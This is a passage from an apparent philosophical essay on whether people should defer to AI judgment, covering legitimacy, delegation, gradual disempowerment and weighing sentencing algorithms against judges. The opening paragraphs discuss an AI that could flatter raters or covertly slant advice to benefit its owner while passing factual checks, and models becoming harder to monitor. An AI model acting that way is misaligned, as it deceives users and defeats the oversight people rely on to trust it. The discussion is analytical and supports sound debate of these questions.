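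An AI system's honesty is hardest to test on the questions where deferring to it would matter most. Developers can reward a system for being correct only when its answers can be checked. Otherwise, they can reward only answers that they or their raters approve of, which may teach the system to say what people like to hear. A system could also answer a million factual questions accurately and then slant its advice on taxes to benefit its owner, and no one could detect the slant from its factual record.

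Alexander's argument therefore depends mostly on his condition that people first satisfy themselves that the AI is aligned. Teslo doubts that anyone could establish this, and the companies are not confident either. Amodei wrote that people may not be able to trust AI's work on alignment research. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable. These statements concern current systems, and better inspection methods may one day show whether an AI is aligned. Until then, people who defer to an AI will be trusting its honesty largely because it answered honestly on questions where dishonesty would have been caught.

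Another response is to take a superintelligence's opinion seriously without adopting it automatically, and to use one's own reason as much as possible. Tsai and Ku (2024) recommend this in *Why AI may undermine phronesis and what to do about it* and call it *epistemic heed*. *Phronesis* is Aristotle's word for practical wisdom, the ability to judge well in particular situations, and other philosophers had warned that relying on AI could erode it. Even if robots become wiser than people, as Kahneman expected, people who stop judging for themselves may lose what wisdom they have. Epistemic heed works well when people can follow the machine's argument. If they can't, and they still disagree with the conclusion after thinking hard, they have to decide whether to trust the machine or themselves.

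### What people would want if they knew more

Some supporters of deference would have the machine work out what people would want if they knew more and thought more carefully, and then act on that rather than on its own values. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, proposed a version of this in 2004 called *coherent extrapolated volition*. The idea resembles substituted judgment for an unconscious patient, but the machine would predict the choices of hypothetical, better-informed versions of voters, and the real voters are awake and may object.

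This version is easier to test than plain deference, at least over short distances. Researchers could use the constructivist's test, comparing a system's predictions with what people conclude after deliberating. Success on many issues would show that the system can model how people's views develop. The case would be stronger if people who started with opposing views ended up agreeing, and if they later saw their change of mind as an improvement rather than the result of manipulation.

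The results might instead show that there is no definite view to predict. Suppose researchers randomly divide 1,000 people into two groups that read the same arguments about a wealth tax in opposite orders. If 62% of the first group and 41% of the second end up in favor, the order determines the final view of roughly one person in five, and perhaps more. For each of them, "what she would want if she knew more" has at least two answers. Somebody would have to choose the order, and that choice could decide the policy.

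The LessWrong post *three thoughts on civilisational handoff* divides the problem into three stages, in which an AI would learn people's judgments, infer values from them and then find a consensus among those values. Citing the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's essay *On the limits of idealized values*, the post predicts obstacles at the second stage even with unlimited data and intelligence. It predicts that the third will be "a complete mess". Better information wouldn't necessarily help with the third stage, since Ann, Ben and Cara's votes formed a cycle even though they knew exactly how much money each policy would give them.

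Short experiments also can't confirm predictions about what people would want after decades of reflection, or after learning things that no human yet understands. If a system correctly predicts what people want after a week of discussion, that is some evidence that it could do so for a year, but much weaker evidence that it could for a century. The variant is most useful for decisions where people lack a few identifiable facts.

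### Why being right may not be enough

Even if the first three premises were true, the fourth might be false. The political philosopher David Estlund argues that being right does not give someone authority over others. A transport economist may know better than anyone else in a city what the bus fares should be, but that doesn't entitle her to set them. Residents could accept every figure in her report and still question her authority to do so.

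Amodei makes a similar argument against rule by AI. He writes that supporters of autocracy have claimed for thousands of years that it makes better or faster decisions than democracy. He doubts this, but thinks that even if it were true, people should never give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency or security. He says this argument "applies word for word against governance by AI."

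Some of the usual arguments against autocracy apply less well to AI. Kings have often enriched their families or started wars for glory, and a well-designed AI might do neither. But a king needs soldiers and taxpayers, who can refuse to cooperate. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, points out in *These Parchment Barriers* that automation could remove this check, because a state with autonomous weapons and revenue from data centers would no longer need most people's consent. An AI government might therefore be more benevolent than a bad king but much harder to overthrow.

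More accurate decisions don't answer the argument from legitimacy in either case, though how much weight it deserves is debatable. Amodei's "never" is strong, since many people would accept less say over their government for a time if the alternative were a famine. They may also care less about having a say in routine decisions than in whether their country goes to war. Ball defended human control on different grounds in an October lecture at Harvard, arguing that it is justified because humans built society and civilization. The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI* agrees with his conclusion but objects that he gives little account of what makes human rule valuable. It also warns that his remedies could leave AI in the hands of a few companies or the government.

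### Delegating authority and taking it back

Estlund's objection applies to someone who takes power on the grounds that she is right, and it is much weaker if people give her the power. Elected legislatures already let central banks set interest rates, and few people think this makes a country an autocracy, partly because the legislature can change the law. Voters could likewise authorize an AI to set bus fares, or even tax rates, and withdraw the authority if they disliked the results. The same reasoning underlies public control of sentencing algorithms, which would let a community condemn crimes through a program it had chosen.

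This reply holds only if voters have agreed. In 2025, Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, acknowledged using AI for advice, and critics complained that they "didn't vote for ChatGPT." The Washington Times (2025) argued that even if the AI's suggestions were sound, voters had never agreed to hand policy to a private tool they couldn't inspect. But Swedes had elected the parliament that chose Kristersson, and it could still remove him if he took bad advice, so he had delegated much less than his critics implied. Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* raises a more basic problem of consent, arguing that a legitimate process would begin with whether to build such powerful AI at all, and that Amodei has largely made that decision for everyone else. In a September CBS interview quoted in the piece, he suggested joint oversight by several elected governments, which would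 take years to arrange.

Governments may find it harder to take authority back from an AI than to give it. If a finance ministry lets an AI write its budgets from 2030, most of the officials who once wrote them will have retired by 2050, and their successors will only have reviewed the AI's work. Parliament can still repeal the law that allowed this, but it may not notice that the budgets have become worse, and if it does, it may have nobody who can write a better one.

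A reader's comment on *three thoughts on civilisational handoff* describes how people could lose the skill to make these decisions without noticing. People learn to judge difficult work by doing similar work themselves, and reviewing someone else's proposals doesn't give them the same practice. Their reviews may sound competent long after they have lost the ability to produce an alternative. If the AI performs well, nothing exposes the loss, and keeping trained people on the payroll looks like waste. The commenter offers no measurements, and people may keep more skill than this suggests. The risk is greatest where no outcome measure would reveal a decline.

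The post says AIs might well hand decisions back to people, and advises against dismantling human institutions in the meantime. A government could go further by making every delegation expire after, say, four years unless the legislature renewed it, and by having officials write some budgets without AI help. Both measures would cost money and sometimes produce worse decisions, but they would also give voters human decisions to compare with the AI's.

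OpenAI's undated statement instead proposes limiting how far superintelligence may exceed human ability, even if it is perfectly aligned, because people may be unable to control something they can't understand. The limits could loosen as safety methods and people's capabilities improve. Mowshowitz doubts that any company has a workable plan for staying in charge of superintelligence, and thinks every alternative to handover is at least as bad, except not building it.

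### Losing decisions to competition

These arguments all concern whether people should hand decisions over to machines. This may happen whether or not it is justified, because *actual displacement* requires only that people stop deciding. *Justified displacement* also requires a reason to think the machine's decisions are better, or at least good enough given their lower cost, and the authority to let the machine make them.

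Imagine a city that replaces the caseworkers who allocate public housing:

| | Caseworkers | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per application | $400 | $15 |
| Time to decide | 6 weeks | 1 day |
| Whether homes went to the right families | Unknown | Unknown |

The mayor can announce the lower cost and faster decisions at the next election. Neighboring cities that keep their caseworkers now look slow and expensive, so they switch too. The savings are real, and a family waiting for a home benefits from a quick answer. But nobody has shown that the machine chooses the right families, and its choices could be worse than the caseworkers', for example if it favors applicants with tidy paperwork.

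Competition between companies could have the same effect on a much larger scale. In *The Silent Consensus*, an essay on OpenAI's website that gives his own views, Ball imagines a company whose AI systems do its research, negotiate its contracts and allocate its capital better than even AI-assisted people could. Human managers would only slow it down, so its owners would have a strong incentive to stop intervening. If this happened across the economy, markets might come to serve the demands of machines as much as those of people, even if no owner believed that AI ought to run the world.

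Researchers call the wider process *gradual disempowerment*. Governments and companies currently have to consider what people want to some extent, partly because they depend on people's work, taxes and spending. As AI replaces human labor, this dependence weakens. The effects can then spread through society. Companies that profit from automation can fund political campaigns and shape what people read, and voters who have come to see automation as normal are less likely to restrict it. Each step may look sensible on its own, but together they could permanently deprive people of their influence. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Mowshowitz describes a vicious cycle in which people voluntarily give AIs more and more power. He expects this even if each AI does what its user and developer want, and doubts that humanity would survive it for long.

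This is a forecast, and several things could slow or stop the process. Customers may pay extra for a human decision, voters may punish a government whose automated decisions harm them, and laws can require a person to decide, as EU law does for court judgments. These checks work best when people can see that something has gone wrong, so they are weaker in cases like the housing office, where a family that should have received a home may never find out.

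AI development already shows some of this pressure. According to The Straits Times, Anthropic said in its stock market listing filing that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its code in September, and that each new version speeds up work on the next. Much of that code can be tested, so having Claude write it may be justified. But how fast to build more powerful systems is a value judgment, and Amodei says the company doesn't expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive frontier models without meaningful human supervision. Mowshowitz writes that Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, wants the government to require companies to report how much of this work they have automated.

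A company can also choose to slow down. OpenAI says it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September to work on safety and security, and that this put it at a real competitive disadvantage. It now wants shared standards so that companies don't fall behind competitors by taking such precautions.

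## Whether a comparison needs an optimal decision

People can often compare two options without knowing the best one, so an argument for replacing human judgment doesn't need an optimal decision as its benchmark. A mayor who replaces housing caseworkers with a machine needs a reason to think that the machine chooses families better than the caseworkers do, or about as well for less money. To make that comparison, she needs a list of the aims that matter and a way to measure each one. If the machine does better on some aims and worse on others, she also needs at least a rough idea of how much each aim counts.

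### Sen's case for comparing without an ideal

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen argued in *The Idea of Justice* (2009) that people can compare options without first identifying the best one. He was criticizing philosophers, especially John Rawls, who start by working out what a perfectly just society would be like. Crooked Timber's *Amartya Sen’s Redundancy and Priority Claims in The Idea of Justice* (2010) quotes his claim that identifying fully just arrangements is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for choosing between real policies or institutions.

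Sen thinks people don't need to know the best option to compare two others. They can find out whether Kilimanjaro is taller than Mount McKinley without knowing that Everest is the tallest mountain, and campaigners against slavery didn't have to agree on a perfectly just society to see that abolition would make their own less unjust. He also thinks knowing the best option isn't enough to rank the others, because an option can resemble the best one without being good. Someone whose favorite drink is red wine may prefer white wine to a mixture of the two, although the mixture is more like red. Similarly, a perfect court would make no mistakes and would need no appeals, but abolishing appeals in a real court would probably make it worse.

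Mountains are easy to compare because everybody measures height in the same way. A reviewer of Sen's book in La Vie des idées, a French online magazine, objects that comparing options for justice also requires deciding what to measure, such as liberty or collective happiness. The reviewer allows that Sen may be right that we don't need to identify the best option, but points out that Sen offers no single criterion for comparing the others. Sen would accept this description, because he thinks public reasoning can rank some options and may leave others unranked, and that an incomplete ranking is often enough to act on.

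### Comparing algorithms with the courts that exist

Vincent Chiao, the legal scholar whose program would show judges how their colleagues had sentenced, applies the comparative approach to criminal justice. Police, prosecutors and judges already predict who is dangerous, so he thinks the choice is between ways of predicting. He would compare an algorithm with the track record of officials in existing courts, who often decide quickly and with little information, rather than with human judgment at its best.

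Chiao's test for racial bias lets researchers compare judges with an algorithm without having to describe a perfectly fair court. For each stage of the criminal process, they compare the racial mix of the people who enter it with the mix of those who receive the harsher treatment. Suppose 40% of the defendants at bail hearings are Black. If 48% of those whom judges jail are Black, the judges have added eight percentage points. If the figure for an algorithm is 43%, it has added three. If the algorithm also predicts more accurately, it is better on both accuracy and bias. The test doesn't show that the original 40% was fair, because police may have arrested Black people too readily. Chiao acknowledges this limit, and says that if accuracy and fairness conflict, the political community has to decide between them.

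The criminologists van Wingerden and Plesničar reply to Chiao in *Artificial Intelligence and Sentencing*. They agree that a change can be worthwhile even if it improves only a little on current practice. But they argue that nobody can tell whether a change is an improvement without knowing the ideal it is meant to approach.

Knowing what a change should improve could mean having an aim, such as jailing fewer innocent people, or having a complete description of the perfect court. Chiao needs only the aim. Anyone who can describe the perfect court must have used some values to recognize it as perfect, and can apply those values directly to real courts. If jailing innocent people is wrong, a court that jails 10 of them is better than one that jails 20, other things being equal.

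The reply is stronger for the length of a sentence, because a sentence can be too long or too short. Whether six months is better than eight depends on roughly where the right sentence lies, but not on the exact figure. If errors in both directions are equally bad, six months is better whenever the right sentence is below seven. Someone who thinks the offender deserves one month and someone who thinks he deserves five can therefore agree on six over eight, though someone who thinks he deserves a year would prefer eight. The argument from noise requires even less information, because reducing noise lowers the average squared error wherever the right sentence lies, as long as the average sentence stays the same.

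Van Wingerden and Plesničar ask whether judges or machines are better at making legitimate decisions, without using an ideal sentence as a benchmark. Leiden Law Blog's *Would you rather be sentenced by a human or a machine?* summarizes their criteria. Machines do better on consistency, judges do better at conveying a moral message, and neither is transparent. These findings are useful but don't produce an overall winner, because people who accept all of them could still disagree about whether consistency or the moral message matters more.

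Crooked Timber suggests that an ideal becomes necessary here, because people need a theory of the ideal to weigh principles against one another. An ideal probably would not help much. If the perfect court protects the public completely and never punishes anyone too harshly, it never has to trade one aim for the other, so it doesn't show how to make the trade. If the ideal is instead the best court that people could build, they would already have to weigh the two aims to identify it.

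### Improvements that lead away from something better

The philosopher A. John Simmons, who defends Rawls's approach, has a different objection. A climber can tell which way is up without knowing where the highest peak is, but if she always goes up, she may end up on top of a foothill. A reform that makes a society more just today could likewise make it harder to reach a much more just society later.

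Gaus (2018) gives an example with four kinds of economic decision. Officials, voters or a market could make each of them, which allows 81 combinations. The scores below are how just each combination is, according to a person whose ideal is a form of market socialism:

| Arrangement | Public goods | Private goods | Incomes | Jobs | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | Officials | Market | Market | Market | 50 |
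| Officials take over incomes | Officials | Market | Officials | Market | 60 |
| Voters take over public goods | Voters | Market | Market | Market | 40 |
| Ideal | Voters | Market | Voters | Voters | 100 |

Letting officials set incomes raises the score, but in this person's view it leads away from the ideal by giving power to an expert elite. Letting people vote on public goods brings society closer to the ideal but lowers the score, because the rich could use their wealth to control the votes. Gaus calls this dilemma "The Choice", and it arises because institutions affect one another. If each of the four decisions contributed separately to justice, people could improve them one at a time, and each improvement would bring society closer to the ideal. Gaus argues that with more institutions and more interactions between them, the dilemma becomes almost certain.

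According to the Niskanen Center's *Political idealism leads us astray*, Gaus thinks Sen is more right than wrong because the ideal's score of 100 is largely a guess. Nobody has lived under an arrangement so different from the present one, and Gaus expects people to revise the guess drastically as they get closer to it. He therefore doesn't conclude that people should head for the ideal.

A court that is considering a machine could face a similar dilemma. Suppose its judges score 50 and a private company's sentencing program would score 60. The legislature could instead spend ten years debating the aims of punishment and building a public program. That would end with a score of 80 if the project worked and 45 if it failed. Buying the private program now would rule out the public one, because experienced judges would leave and the company would own the data. If only the final score matters,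 the court should wait when the public program's chance of success, *p*, satisfies

80*p* + 45(1 − *p*) > 60,

which means a chance of more than about 43%. The court needs estimates of where each path leads, and these may be poor, but it doesn't need to know what a perfect court would be like. Simmons's objection is a good reason to compare long-term plans as well as immediate changes. It is also a reason to prefer a change that the court could reverse, since today's estimates may turn out to be wrong.

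### Dominance and weights

Comparison can go some way even when people haven't agreed on how much each aim counts. Suppose a country has two aims in sentencing and scores its judges and two machines from 0 to 10 on each:

| | Protecting the public | Avoiding excessive punishment | Average with equal weights | Average with 55% on protection | Average with 65% on protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
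| Judges | 6 | 7 | 6.5 | 6.45 | 6.35 |
| Machine X | 7 | 7 | **7** | **7** | 7 |
| Machine Y | 9 | 4 | 6.5 | 6.75 | **7.25** |

Machine X dominates the judges because it protects the public better and is no worse at avoiding excessive punishment. Everyone who gives protection any weight should therefore prefer it to the judges. Machine Y is much better than the judges at protecting the public but much worse at avoiding excessive punishment. If protection has weight *w* and avoiding excessive punishment has weight 1 − *w*, the judges score 6*w* + 7(1 − *w*) = 7 − *w*, and Y scores 9*w* + 4(1 − *w*) = 4 + 5*w*. Y beats the judges only when *w* is above 0.5, and it beats X only when *w* is above 0.6.

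People can use these results without agreeing on an exact weight. Voters whose weights range from 0.65 to 0.9 disagree a lot about punishment, but all of them should choose Y. In *Incomplete Ideal Theory* (2019), the philosopher Amy Berg proposes making progress through *incompletely theorized agreements*, in which people agree on a particular step without agreeing on the theory behind it. Replacing the judges with X could be such a step. One voter might support it to prevent burglaries and another to prevent murders, without either having to persuade the other.

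Dominance becomes rarer as the number of aims grows. Suppose a machine has an 80% chance of being better than judges on any given aim, independently of the others. It has a 64% chance of being better on two aims, but only a 33% chance of being better on all five of the aims that American jurisdictions share. In practice the aims aren't independent, and a machine with much better information might improve on several at once. But doing worse than judges on a single aim is enough to rule out dominance. If judges are better than X at explaining a sentence to the victim, anyone who cares about that has to weigh it against X's extra protection.

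The scores also depend on how researchers measure each aim. X might prevent more crimes than the judges because it prevents many thefts, while the judges prevent more of the serious assaults. X then scores better on protecting the public if researchers count crimes, but the judges may score better if researchers measure the harm to victims, in which case X no longer dominates them.

In *Machine Decisions and Human Consequences*, Scantamburlo, Charlesworth and Cristianini (2018) examine a British tool that predicts reoffending. They use four separate benchmarks: accuracy, fairness, transparency, and respect for privacy and free expression. They note that lawyers, computer scientists and the public can mean different things by "privacy" or "equality". Two groups could therefore agree that privacy matters and still give the same tool different scores.

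A statement such as "protection carries more than half the weight" means little until people know what a point on each scale represents. If researchers doubled all the scores for protection, the judges would have 12 and Y would have 18, even though nothing about the courts had changed. Y would then beat the judges whenever *w* was above one-third. X would still dominate the judges, because dominance depends only on which option is better on each aim. Dominance, where a machine achieves it, is therefore a much safer basis for replacing people than a weighted average.

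### When no option is best

Sen distinguishes an *optimal* option, which is at least as good as every other available option, from a *maximal* one, which no available option beats. The two can differ only when people cannot rank some pairs of options.

He illustrates this with the story of a donkey that starved because it couldn't decide between two haystacks. Suppose the donkey couldn't rank the haystacks, even as equals. Then neither was optimal, because neither was at least as good as the other. But both were maximal, and eating from either would have been much better than starving. Someone who refuses to act until they find an optimal option can make the same mistake.

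Without agreed weights, X and Y are both maximal in the sentencing example, because neither is better than the other on both aims. The judges aren't maximal, because X dominates them. If the two aims cover everything that matters, a country that keeps its judges is making a mistake, but no one can show from these scores that adopting X or Y would be one.

Suppose two sentences for the same burglar are both maximal, and a judge chooses one while a machine recommends the other. No one can show that either choice was wrong. Chiao accepts that there is often a range of equally justifiable sentences, but points out that many sentences still fall outside it. An algorithm could identify the range and leave the choice within it to the judge. This would improve her decisions by ruling out bad sentences, without having to identify the best one.

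The philosopher Ruth Chang thinks the options in such choices can be *on a par*, meaning that they are comparable and similar in overall value, but neither is better and they are not exactly equal. People usually assume that better, worse and equal are the only possibilities. Suppose a judge finds 12 months in prison and a treatment order evenly matched for Ray, the burglar with a heroin addiction. If the two were exactly equal, a slightly better clinic would make treatment the better choice. But the judge may reasonably find the choice just as hard as before, because the improvement is too small to decide between such different options.

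Chang thinks a person facing options on a par can commit to one of them and so give herself a reason to choose it. This is an attractive account of choosing a career, but it is less clear how it applies to a judge, whose commitment determines what happens to someone else. In the dispute over replacing human judgment, though, parity has the same consequence as an incomplete ranking. Neither option is better, so choosing either one is not a mistake.

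An opponent can reply that the judge doesn't know which option is better. If a machine discovered that treatment orders like Ray's nearly always fail, a choice that had seemed evenly balanced might turn out to have an answer. Sen allows for this by distinguishing *tentative* gaps in a ranking, which more information or thought might fill, from *assertive* ones, where the options can't be ranked. People often can't tell which kind of gap they face, so neither they nor a machine's supporters should assume they know whether a hard decision has a better answer.

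A series of choices can also be wrong even if each one seems acceptable. Suppose the country starts with machine X, changes to Y, and after an election goes back to its judges. Without agreed weights, Y is neither better nor worse than X, and the judges are neither better nor worse than Y. But going from X to the judges is a change for the worse by the country's own standards. A machine could warn the legislature about this without favoring any particular weights, and it might be good at detecting such mistakes across hundreds of laws.

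### Replacing people at one task or at every task

A supporter of replacing people at one task can show dominance, meaning that the machine does at least as well on every criterion and better on at least one, or can ask the public to weight the criteria and then test which decision-maker scores higher. Bagaric and Wolf's proposal for sentencing uses the second method, with a legislature publishing the weight of each factor. Ryberg's criteria for replacing judges are hard to meet because they require more than such a comparison, including a correct theory of punishment. A separate objection is that no one may have the authority to make the replacement, and this might apply even to a dominant machine.

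Supporters of the claim that human judgment in general is obsolete would have to show that machines are better at every decision, including granting bail, setting bus fares and allocating homes. Some of these decisions compete for the same money, so supporters would also have to compare a shorter wait for housing with a lower risk of burglary. They would also have to show that machines are better at deciding how much each aim should count.

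If machines outperformed people in a thousand tasks, each scored with weights that people chose, that would be very strong evidence that machines apply weights better than people do, and a good reason to use machines for the next task of that kind. But it would be little evidence of who chooses weights better, because people chose them every time. Kahneman's advice to replace people whenever possible could be right for all thousand tasks even if his prediction that little would remain for people to do was wrong.

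When two options are on a par, even a very capable machine can't choose better than a sensible person, because neither option is better. The machine could still be cheaper or faster, which may be reason enough to use it, but it wouldn't be correcting people's judgment, because they were already deciding well.

### Whether a machine could choose the weights

Someone who thinks human judgment will become obsolete can reply that machines may also propose better weights than people do. A machine could analyze more history than any legislator, collect the views of millions of people and identify consequences that everyone else missed. It isn't obvious that only humans can choose weights.

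Suppose the legislature puts 55% of the weight on protecting the public and 45% on avoiding excessive punishment. Under these weights, X has the highest score. A machine then proposes putting 65% on protection, which would make Y the winner. By the machine's weights, changing from X to Y raises the score from 7 to 7.25. By the legislature's weights, the same change lowers it from 7 to 6.75. Each set of weights supports its own choice, so the machine can't use its proposed weights to show that they are better. It needs some further standard, and this starts a regress:

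1. The legislature and the machine disagree about a decision, so they need weights to compare the options.
2. They disagree about the weights, so they need a standard for comparing weights.
3. If they disagree about that standard, they need another one to compare standards.

Thomsen's proposal to combine theories of punishment according to their probability of being true works at the second step. He defends it with the example of a judge who thinks one moral theory has a 55% chance of being right and another a 45% chance. Under the first theory, sentence A is slightly better than sentence B. Under the second, B is permissible but A is horrendous. Thomsen thinks she should choose B, because it is only slightly worse than A if the first theory is right and avoids a terrible wrong if the second is.

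Many people would agree with Thomsen about this case. But a judge who always follows the theory she thinks most likely to be true would choose A. If a machine uses Thomsen's rule and the judge uses hers, they have reached the third step. Thomsen says his rule faces important theoretical challenges. Even if a machine had excellent arguments for it, somebody would still have to judge whether they were good.

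The regress could stop if, for example, the disagreement turns out to be about facts. Legislators who put 65% of the weight on protection because they wrongly believe that crime is rising may change the weight when a machine corrects them, and they would regard the new weight as better by their own standards.

A machine might also find that people's weights contradict one another. Suppose a government will spend up to $9 million to prevent a death in hospital but only $2 million to prevent one on the roads. If each budget could prevent more deaths at those prices, moving $18 million from hospitals to roads would allow two more deaths in hospital and prevent nine on the roads. Anyone who thinks these deaths are equally bad should support the change. The machine would then have improved the weights without supplying a moral standard of its own, although people who see a relevant difference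 between the deaths could still object.

Competing standards sometimes support the same decision. Standards that put 65%, 70% and 80% of the weight on protection all favor machine Y, so the legislature doesn't have to choose among them unless they disagree in a later case. Putting off that choice is probably the most useful response in practice, because people often need to settle only one case at a time. It can't support a claim about every decision, since the standards will disagree in some cases.

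If moral realists are right, there may also be correct weights, which would end the regress. But people would have no list of those weights to check a machine's against.

The regress affects people too. A legislature that puts 55% of the weight on protection can't justify the figure by an endless series of further standards, so it usually settles it by a vote. The regress therefore doesn't show that people choose weights better than machines do, or give a reason to ignore a machine's proposal. If voters adopt the machine's 65% after hearing its arguments, the machine will have contributed most to finding the new weight, but the voters will still have judged whether to accept it.
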